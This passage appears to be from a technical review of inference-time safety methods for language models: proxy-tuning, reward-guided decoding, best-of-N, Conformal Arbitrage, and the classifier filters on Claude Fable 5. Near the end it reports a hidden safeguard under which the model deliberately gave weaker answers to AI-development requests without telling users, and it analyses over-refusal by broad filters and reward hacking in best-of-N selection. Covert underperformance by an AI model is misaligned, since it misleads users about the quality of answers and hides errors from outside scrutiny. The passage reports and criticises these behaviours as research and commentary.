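Running several large specialists is expensive, and so is training them. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, train only a small model and use it to steer a large, untrained one. For each token they compute

logit = large model + α · (small tuned model − small untuned model)

The difference in brackets measures how training changed the small model. If training multiplied the small model's odds of choosing "Sorry" over "Sure" by five, then α = 1 multiplies the large model's odds by five too. The difference takes the place of the reward in the exact solution, so proxy-tuning approximates training the large model on the reward that the small one learned.

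Liu and colleagues steered the 70B version of Llama 2 with the 7B chat model and its untuned counterpart.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
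| Truthful and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On average, steering closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models, but it closed only about half of the gap in mathematics. The toxicity result is impressive, but it shows only that the model stopped continuing hateful text. Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which the small chat model could pass on to the large one.

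As the steering strength α was raised from 0.2 to 2.0, answers to the questions about truthfulness became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. The researchers suspect that stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often. Steering also made wording such as "I cannot provide" more common.

Proxy-tuning extends naturally to two goals. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used DPO to train one 7B specialist for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They then steered a 70B model with

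logit = large model + w · (helpful − untuned) + (1 − w) · (harmless − untuned)

Changing w produced a smooth trade-off on prompts from Anthropic's data. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B model improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to GPT-4's ratings.

A small specialist still limits the combined predictions. In other experiments, Mitchell and colleagues found that a larger base model mostly made answers more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly made them more helpful. A small safety specialist might also misjudge a subtle request that a large one would handle correctly.

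The small models add little computation, and they can speed up generation through speculative decoding, in which the small tuned model drafts several tokens and the other models check the whole draft in one pass. The program keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement. This raised the speed of a steered 70B model from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on one set of questions without changing its answers.

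*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) also uses the drafts to switch between putting usefulness first and putting safety first. The switch depends on how often the large model and a small safety-trained model agree. Agreement is high on harmless requests because both models tend to answer them.

### One model with contrasting prompts

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the specialists with prompts. Each goal has an expert prompt that encourages good answers and an adversarial prompt that encourages bad ones. To write these prompts, the team generates answers to sample questions, scores the answers with a reward model, and uses the best and worst as examples for generating even better and even worse ones. A commercial language model then reads the final answers and writes one instruction that would produce the good answers and another that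 would produce the bad ones.

During generation, the model processes the text once with each prompt. A token's probability is proportional to

w · p(token | helpful prompt) / p(token | unhelpful prompt) + (1 − w) · p(token | safe prompt) / p(token | unsafe prompt)

These ratios can be misleading for very rare tokens. A nonsensical token with a probability of 0.0001 under one prompt and 0.000001 under the other has a ratio of 100. Fu and colleagues therefore exclude any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the expert prompt.

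Adding the ratios also loses a useful property of MOD. Suppose one token has a helpfulness ratio of 10 and a safety ratio of 0.1, and another has a ratio of 2 for both. With equal weights, the sum gives the first token 5.05 and the second 2, so it favours the unsafe token. A weighted product, as in MOD, gives them 1 and 2, so it favours the second token.

The method worked better on some models than on others. The table shows reward-model scores on Anthropic's data, with each model steered or trained for one goal at a time.

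| Model and goal | Original | Contrasting prompts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, helpfulness | 1.43 | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Phi-2, harmlessness | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B, helpfulness | 0.47 | 1.03 | 2.68 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmlessness | −0.17 | −0.03 | 2.77 |

On Phi-2, prompts worked about as well as training, which itself achieved little. On Llama 2, prompts produced only a small part of the improvement from training. Prompts are an easy way to adjust a model's balance between helpfulness and safety, but a poor substitute for safety training.

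### Costs and requirements

Every method in this family computes several predictions for each token. MOD with two 7B specialists needs about 28 GB of memory for the weights at the usual 16-bit precision, twice as much as one model. If the specialists are LoRA adapters on a shared base model, the extra memory is small, but the model still has to run once per specialist. For two goals, contrasting prompts need only one set of weights but four passes per token.

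The delay can be larger than the extra passes alone would cause. When Chan and colleagues combined two prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, the average time per answer rose from 0.33 to 1.93 seconds. Two passes should take only about twice as long as one, so much of the delay probably came from their software. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten partial answers took 4.62 seconds.

When a method combines different models, they must also share a vocabulary, because the program adds their scores token by token. Chan and colleagues avoided this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for single bytes, but their method took 76 to 155 seconds per answer. The program also needs access to the logits, which companies often restrict. Liu and colleagues could get GPT-3.5's probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they could steer it only on multiple-choice questions.

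*We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) trains a separate pathway for each of its three goals and combines their predictions with equal weights. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines model merging with guided decoding.

With any of these methods, as with weight averaging, a user who controls the weighting can also turn safety down.

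## Steering a frozen model with reward scores

Most ways of combining predictions need a specialist model for each goal. A developer who has only a reward model and a cost model can still steer a frozen language model by using their scores to choose among its candidate outputs. The developer can apply the scores to complete responses or use them during generation.

### Best-of-N

The simplest method works on complete responses:

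1. Sample N responses to the prompt independently.
2. Score each response.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), best-of-N is simple, needs no extra training and works with almost any model. The developer can also change the reward score at any time.

The result depends heavily on what the score measures. In the cleaning example, answer A refuses, B explains the danger and C adds the recipe. The frozen model gives these answers 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. If the program draws four samples and scores them for helpfulness alone, it returns C whenever C is among them, which happens 94% of the time. This raises the expected cost from 1.00 to 1.88.

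### Scoring unfinished text

Best-of-N discards all but one of the responses it generates. Token-level guidance tries to avoid this waste by adding a score to the log-probability of each possible next token:

score(token) = log π_ref(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far + token)

Adding w · r has the same effect as multiplying the token's probability by exp(w · r) and rescaling. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, and the reward for "Sorry" is one point higher. With w = 1, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.64.

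The difficulty is that r now has to judge a fragment. If B and C both begin with "Never mix", nothing in those two words shows whether a safety warning or a recipe will follow. Chittepu and colleagues compare three ways of scoring such a fragment:

- **ARGS** uses a reward model built for complete responses. Its training included no fragments, so its scores for them may mean little.
- **PARGS** trains a reward model on fragments, and gives each one the label of the response it came from. If judges prefer B to C for safety, the opening of B counts as safer than the opening of C, even when the words are identical.
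- **Controlled decoding** trains a value function, which predicts the average score of the finished response if the frozen model continues from the fragment.

The value function is the soundest of the three and did best in their tests. A developer can train it by sampling complete responses, scoring them, and teaching it to predict the final score from every prefix. Since C follows "Never mix" five times out of eight, the predicted cost of that opening is 5/8 × 2 = 1.25.

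But this prediction assumes the rest of the response will be unguided. Suppose the program scores responses by helpfulness minus 1.5 times cost, so that A gets 0, B gets 1 and C gets −1. The average score after "Never mix" is −0.25, which is lower than the refusal's 0, even though the best answer, B, starts with those words. Guidance with w = 1 then produces a refusal 24% of the time, compared with 17% for the exact solution to the training objective with β = 1. The exact solution gives more weight to good continuations, but computing it requires considering every possible continuation.

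Another approach, used in *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024), is to extend each of the most probable next tokens by a fixed number of tokens and score the extended text. The program then keeps the token with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted score.

The table shows the share of responses that evaluators judged harmless or helpful.

| Method | Harmless (openly harmful questions) | Harmless (Anthropic data) | Helpful (Anthropic data) |
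|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| DeAL, harmlessness score | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness score | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, both scores | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Steering for helpfulness or harmlessness alone made the other worse, while steering with both scores improved both. The percentages are all consistent with only 30 prompts per test, so the ten-point gap in harmlessness between the combined score and the harmlessness score would be three responses.

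### Finding the price of harm

With any of these methods, the developer has to decide how much weight to give harm relative to helpfulness. LARA, which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, calculates this weight, λ, from a limit τ on the average harm score, the same constraint that Safe RLHF enforces through retraining. LARA then scores each response by r − λc, where r is the response's helpfulness score and c is its harm score.

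For a given λ, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β). LARA finds the right price by minimising a quantity called the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_y[exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y))/β)]] + λ · τ

The inner average is over the frozen model's responses to a prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. The slope of g equals τ minus the reweighted policy's expected cost. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so the expected cost equals the budget τ. If the policy already meets the budget at λ = 0, λ stays at zero.

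Expected cost falls as λ rises because a larger λ reduces the weight of harmful responses more than that of harmless ones. The rate of change is −Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Variance is never negative, so raising λ never increases the expected cost. If every response to a prompt is equally harmful, the variance for that prompt is zero and changing λ has no effect on it.

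Because expected cost falls as the multiplier rises, the program can find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving a range. It tries the midpoint, then keeps the lower half if the expected cost is below the budget and the upper half if it is above. In the cleaning example with β = 1 and τ = 0.5, this gives a multiplier of about 1.2, the same as in Safe RLHF. The program can reuse the same scored responses at every step. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

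They also proved that the estimated Lagrange multiplier approaches the true one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The error bound is very loose because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. In the cleaning example, with the multiplier limited to 2, that factor is about 26 billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at practical sample sizes.

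In practice, users may send different prompts from those used to set λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values. This accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for kinds of prompts that the sample lacks.

### Why best-of-N can miss the budget

LARA's calibration assumes that responses come from the reweighted policy, which best-of-N only approximates. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them. The table shows the cleaning example with N = 4.

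| Price λ | Order of scores | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | C, B, A | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 1.875 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | B, C, A | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.477 |
| Above 1 | B, A, C | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.125 |

With LARA's cost weight of 1.2, C has the lowest score, so the program returns it only if all four samples are C. This happens with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the expected cost is 0.125, a quarter of the budget. The extra safety comes with more refusals. Any weight between 0.5 and 1 would also meet the budget, with an average helpfulness of 1.24 instead of 0.88.

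The error can also go the other way. With the same multiplier of 1.2, best-of-2 has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, which meets the budget, while a single sample has an expected cost of 1.00, twice the budget. The right multiplier therefore depends on N, which the dual function does not include.

A real system averages over many prompts and a wide range of scores, which smooths out these jumps. In LARA's tests with best-of-20, the average cost was only 0.13 to 0.14 below the budget at four settings. Still, a developer could easily check this by running best-of-N on the calibration responses at several penalty weights, then choose the lowest weight that meets the budget.

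### Protecting the worst-served goal

Some developers may not know what budget or weighting to choose. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, propose a method, RMOD, that protects whichever goal is doing worst. It seeks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

max over π, min over w:  Σ w_g · V_g(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

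V_g(π) is the predicted final score for goal g, and the weights w_g are nonnegative and sum to one. For a fixed policy, the least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring goal, so the policy can improve its worst-case result only by raising that score.

In the main tests, RMOD built each response in blocks of 16 tokens:

1. Sample 16 possible next blocks.
2. Predict the final helpfulness and harmlessness after each block, using learned value functions.
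3. Starting from equal weights, adjust them step by step to find the least favourable combination.
4. Keep the block with the highest weighted score, and repeat.

With a large β, the weights stay close to equal. With a small one, nearly all the weight can go to one goal.

Among the methods Son and colleagues tested, RMOD had the highest reward-model scores on the worst-scoring goal. Its advantage was smaller when GPT-4o judged the responses. On the weaker of the two goals, RMOD's responses beat the unsteered model's 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same kind of decoding with equal weights. With about 1,000 test prompts, this 1.5-point gap could be due to chance.

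A deeper problem is that when scores have no natural zero, which one is "worst" depends on where each zero is set. In the cleaning example, helpfulness runs from 0 to 2, and safety (the cost with its sign reversed) runs from −2 to 0. Safety is always the lower score or tied, so RMOD would give it all the weight. Adding 2 to every safety score would leave the differences between answers unchanged, but with β = 1 it would raise the weight on helpfulness from 0 to about 0.47. A developer who uses RMOD to avoid choosing weights still has to decide which helpfulness and safety scores are equally bad.

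### Too many samples

Reward models make mistakes, and a larger N makes best-of-N more likely to select a response that the reward model has scored too highly. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Bai and colleagues saw the same problem in training.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard responses a safety model considers unsafe, then return the remaining one with the highest reward. In a simulation, 1 in 40 of the responses that passed the filter was unsafe. Safe responses had an average reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while unsafe ones averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so a few unsafe responses got very high rewards. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

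A filter's average accuracy therefore doesn't show how safe best-of-N will be. Suppose 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe response. Best-of-N returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

The effect was much milder in a real model. The team collected 256 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard and ranked them with the helpfulness reward model from Safe RLHF. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the returned responses unsafe at N = 1 and 13.4% at N = 256. When the Skywork reward model ranked the responses instead, the share fell to 6.8% at N = 256. Both rankings used the same responses and filter, so the ranking caused the difference.

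The choice of reward model probably explains much of this. The Safe RLHF reward model scores only helpfulness, so it should give a high score to a harmful answer that fully satisfies the user. Without the accompanying cost model, nothing penalises the harmful answers that get through an imperfect filter.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the effect of N more generally. Let ε be how often the reward model misjudges which of two typical responses is better. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N's win rate falls short of a better policy's by at most

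N · ε · log(1/ε) + shortfall from limited sampling

The first term grows with N because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as before, including those the reward model overrates. The second shrinks with N because more samples are more likely to include good responses that the frozen model rarely produces. The best N balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block prove that with this N, no other way of selecting from the samples has a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

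This result is little help in choosing N for safety. Annotators for BeaverTails agreed on which answer was more helpful only 62% of the time, so an ε of 0.3 is plausible for a reward model. The first term then exceeds 1 at N = 3, but a win rate can never fall short by more than 1. Win rates also treat a catastrophic response the same as a slightly clumsy one, because each counts as one lost comparison.

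Sriraman and Block address this by choosing at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of the samples, instead of always taking the top one. With N = 100 and M = 10, the program picks one of the ten highest-scoring responses. In the example where 1% of responses are unsafe and overrated, this lowers the chance of returning one from 63% to 10%. Drawing more samples does not raise that chance, because no response becomes more than about M times as likely as it was under the frozen model. The developer has to choose M, and a low value gives up some of the benefit of selection.

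Wachi and colleagues similarly limit the shift away from the filtered responses, which protects against a bad ranking but also reduces the benefit of a good one. Their method did better than ordinary selection with the Safe RLHF reward model but worse with Skywork, where 8.7% of its responses were unsafe at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

Stopping early sacrifices little quality, because the benefit of more samples grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, even perfect selection from N samples improves the average by at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. The best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a method for estimating from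 the reward scores alone when further sampling becomes risky. The method covers problems with checkable answers and works best when the scores of correct and incorrect answers form two separate groups, which may not be true of safe and unsafe responses.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, blame over-optimisation partly on the rule of picking the top score. Their system, from September 2026, replaces that rule with a tournament:

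1. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next step of the response.
2. Three LoRA adapters, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score each candidate.
3. The program puts each adapter's seven scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and combines them using the developer's weights.
4. Candidates meet in pairs over five rounds. Each comparison gives a probability of winning, which is closer to 50% when the scores are uncertain, and the results update the candidates' ratings.
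5. The program picks a candidate at random, with better odds for those with higher ratings and scores.

The third step rescales the scores because, in any weighted sum with equal weights, scores that vary more have more influence. Before rescaling, the harmlessness adapter's scores varied about six times as much as the honesty adapter's, so honesty would have had only about 9% of the influence. But rescaling can exaggerate trivial differences. If all seven candidates are almost equally harmless, the tiny gaps between them count as much as the gap between a warning and a recipe would in another batch.

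Karmakar and colleagues prove that Swiss-Knife's selection rule is more stable than picking the candidate with the top score. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny error in their scores can change which one is picked. Under Swiss-Knife's rule, a small error can change the selection probabilities only slightly.

The stability in the theorem comes from choosing at random in the last step. The same reasoning gives a similar guarantee for random selection based directly on the scores, so the theorem does not show that pairwise comparison is responsible for the stability. Pairwise comparison also can't correct a reward model that overrates a harmful candidate, because that candidate will tend to win its comparisons.

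In tests with 120 prompts and seven weightings, Swiss-Knife scored 0.797 on a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty. The unsteered model scored 0.750, and the other four methods, including best-of-N, scored lower still. Quality rose from 0.696 to 0.800, while safety fell from 0.975 to 0.964. In a separate test on 125 prompts, judged toxicity was 47% lower than with a version that used a deterministic rule for comparisons. That version also left the adapters' scores out of the final choice, so the comparison rule may not explain the whole difference.

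Selection may not explain all of the gain in quality either. If the scores follow a bell curve and match the ratings, the program with the main test's settings would choose the best of seven candidates only about a quarter of the time and the worst about 8% of the time. The small model that wrote the candidates had its own instruction training, which may have improved the responses whichever candidate won. Comparing the tournament with a random choice among the same candidates would show how much it adds.

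Developers also get little control over the balance between helpfulness and safety. Swiss-Knife lets them change the weight on each goal instantly, but in these tests that changed its responses very little. The safety score was 0.955 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.973 with all of it on harmlessness. The correlation between the weight on a goal and the score for that goal was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

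### Costs and limits

The table shows how long each method took to generate text, relative to the same study's unsteered model.

| Method | Relative time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 3.1 | Son and colleagues |
| Controlled decoding, 16 candidates per block | 9.8 | Son and colleagues |
| RMOD, 16 candidates per block | 10.3 | Son and colleagues |
| ARGS | 6.0 | Karmakar and colleagues |
| Swiss-Knife, 7 candidates per step | 11.5 | Karmakar and colleagues |

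Best-of-16 took only about three times as long because a processor can generate the responses in parallel, but it still does roughly 16 times the work. Users also see no text until the program has scored all the complete responses. Methods that choose block by block can show text sooner, but they must stop to score candidates after every block. Lookahead takes even more computation. In one of DeAL's tests, the program tried 10 tokens at each step and extended each by up to 32 more, so it could generate 320 extra tokens for every one it kept.

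The reward and cost models also take up memory, and controlled decoding needs a trained value function for each goal. Son and colleagues reduced the computation needed to generate responses by training a copy of the model on RMOD's responses. The copy ran at normal speed and won 57.9% of comparisons on the weaker goal, nearly as many as RMOD. But this requires retraining, and the copy's balance between the goals is fixed.

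Selection also depends on which answers the frozen model generates. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that if a good answer has probability γ, then (1/γ) · log(1/ε) samples are enough to include one with probability at least 1 − ε. In the cleaning example, B has probability 0.3, so ten samples are enough for a 95% chance of including it. If B had probability 0.001, it would take about 3,000. If the model never generated B, best-of-N could only choose between the refusal and the recipe, however many samples it drew and however heavily harm was penalized.

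## Filtering and rerouting requests in deployed systems

When none of a model's candidate answers is acceptable, a deployed system can use a safeguard outside the model. Some developers run a classifier alongside the main model, usually a smaller AI system trained to recognise dangerous content. The classifier inspects the request, the answer or both. If it flags the exchange, the system either blocks the answer or passes the request to a more cautious or less capable model.

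A separate filter leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so a developer can correct the filter without retraining the main model. But the filter can make its own mistakes and keep a harmless user from getting an answer that the main model would have given.

### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter flags can be harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every 1,000 requests, it flags about 11 on average, and about 10 of those are harmless.

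Raising the filter's catch rate to 99% increases the share of alarms that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.0%, while reducing the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 49%. The mix of requests matters just as much. On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, 99% of the original filter's alarms would be correct, so such a test greatly overstates how well the filter will perform in use.

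False alarms also add up over a long session. If each harmless request has a 1% chance of triggering the filter and the errors are independent, a user who sends 20 harmless requests has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

This filter is worth using if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding about 10.5 false alarms. That is much easier to justify when the harmful answer would help with a biological weapon than when it would be a rude joke. Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes each false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. If that answer is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the developer can accept ten times as many false alarms. However, rerouting protects people only if the second model refuses the harmful requests or isn't capable enough to help much with them.

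### Conformal Arbitrage

A developer has to decide how readily the system should hand a request to the more cautious model. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, calculate this from data, so that the average harm stays within a limit α that the developer chooses. Their method uses a helpful model, the Primary, and a cautious Guardian, which can be another model or a human expert. Given a list of candidate answers, it works as follows:

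1. The Primary scores each candidate, for example for helpfulness from 0 to 1.
2. The program keeps the top candidate and any others whose scores are within a threshold λ of it.
3. If only the top candidate is left, the program returns it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses among those that remain.

If the Primary scores one answer 0.90 and a safer one 0.40, the gap is 0.50. The program returns the first answer when λ = 0.35, but when λ = 0.62 it keeps both and the Guardian picks the safer one. The gap measures how strongly the Primary favors the first answer, not how dangerous that answer is. The method therefore uses up the permitted harm on requests where the Primary's scores show the largest gain in helpfulness.

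To set λ, the developer needs a sample of n earlier requests with harm scores for the candidate answers. For each possible λ, the program calculates the excess harm, which is the harm of the answer it would return minus that of the safest candidate. It then chooses the smallest λ for which

(n · average excess harm + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible excess harm. The left side is what the average excess harm would be if the sample included one more request with excess harm B. With 500 requests, a B of 3 and a limit of 0.30, the average excess harm in the sample can be at most about 0.295. The expected excess harm on the next request is then no higher than α. This holds for any sample size and even if the Primary's scores are poor, although poor scores send more requests to the Guardian.

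Overman and Bayati tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two responses to each prompt and human ratings of how severe each response's safety violation is, from 0 to 3. They kept the 3,552 examples in which the severity differed and annotators had judged the more helpful response to be the less safe one. GPT-4.1 acted as the Primary and was instructed to ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that picked the response with the lower severity rating. Each of the 30 trials used 500 examples for calibration and another 500 for testing.

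| Setting | More helpful response chosen | Average excess severity | Requests sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| Limit of 0.50 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 35.6% |
| Limit of 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| Limit of 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0.000 | 100% |

Average severity stayed within every limit, but the gain in helpfulness was small. A system that sent requests to the Guardian at random could match the severity of the 0.30 setting and still choose the more helpful response 28.8% of the time, only 3.7 points less often. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators about which response was more helpful only 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The Guardian chose the more helpful response 15.6% of the time, although it should never have done so in these examples. Presumably the annotators' severity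 ratings sometimes contradicted their direct judgments of which response was safer.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration requests and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, future requests have to come from the same mix as the sample. If the product attracts a new group of users, or a news event prompts many questions about a dangerous subject, average harm can exceed the limit until the developer recalibrates. A threshold set on these 3,552 unusually difficult examples would not suit everyday traffic either.

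The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so a threshold set from one sample can let average severity exceed the limit. At a limit of 0.40, average severity across the 30 trials was 0.379 with a standard deviation of 0.064, so some trials probably exceeded it. As with Safe RLHF, the average can be low even if a few answers are severe. The Guardian in this test had human severity ratings for every response, which a live system would lack. The method also needs a fixed list of candidates, and Overman and Bayati note that applying it to free text would require a new way to measure the loss.

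### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced the same choice on a much larger scale when it released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, on June 9, 2026. According to the launch page, Anthropic used classifiers to detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting Claude's abilities to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests, and the system told users each time. Anthropic gave a small group of security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filter.

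Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being, mainly because many advanced requests are dual-use. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough.

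Anthropic knew that this would affect many harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers flag even though they are probably harmless. A wider margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and the margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier launch. The company later argued that the alternative was to delay access for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the filters.

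At launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and false alarms, so it is not a false-positive rate. If 1 session in 1,000 were harmful and 50 in 1,000 triggered a filter, at least 49 of those 50 would be harmless. The rate also varies widely between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist would see one for most questions.

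Users soon complained about the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the newsletter Interconnects, also describes the biology and cybersecurity filters as quite sensitive. It accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent, but its main criticism is of a safeguard that users could not see.

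### The hidden safeguard

That safeguard applied to requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would answer them, but deliberately less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities. As Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

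Anthropic gave several reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it says it is concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, but uncertain how severe that risk is. Its terms also forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, a rule the company describes as standard in the industry. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for instance by optimising their chips.

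These reasons support a restriction, but not keeping it secret. A user who sees a fallback can report a mistake or try another model. If the weakening is hidden, the user may mistake a poor answer for the best one available, and nobody outside the company can count the false alarms. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it appalling to lose access in this underhand way and described the policy as "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the secrecy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopolistic behaviour.

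Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised for the hidden safeguard. Users could already see when the biology and cybersecurity filters triggered, and Anthropic still defended the breadth of those filters as a deliberate choice.

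Making the safeguard visible did not satisfy critics who objected to the restriction itself. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, argued that restricting AI research also holds back work on diseases such as cancer, and that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows progress. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. He proposed the opposite rule, under which everyone except the leading company could use its top model to develop frontier AI.

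Howard's argument is strong against the goal of slowing AI development overall, because restricting only outsiders leaves the leading developer free to continue. It is weaker against the national security goal, because his proposal would give rival countries the access that Anthropic wants to deny them. Anthropic also said that the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

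### Narrower filters and verified users

The filters did not become steadily narrower. In mid-June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls. When it restored access on July 1, it added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. They consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus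 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity.

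As with refusals, a filter can block fewer requests because it is more accurate or just because it is less cautious. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the share of harmful requests that the filter misses. In August, Anthropic gave a figure for the reduction in blocks, but for harmful requests it said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It likewise described Fable 5.2's safeguards as just as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Both updates may well have been real improvements, but the published reductions alone do not establish that.

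As with the firework question, a better classifier cannot help when a vaccine researcher and an attacker both ask how to grow the same pathogen, so Anthropic checks who is asking. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in those fields. Approved laboratories can then use the stronger model without Anthropic opening it to everyone. Students and independent researchers will probably find it harder to qualify, and their flagged requests still go to a weaker model.

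## Direct comparisons of the three families

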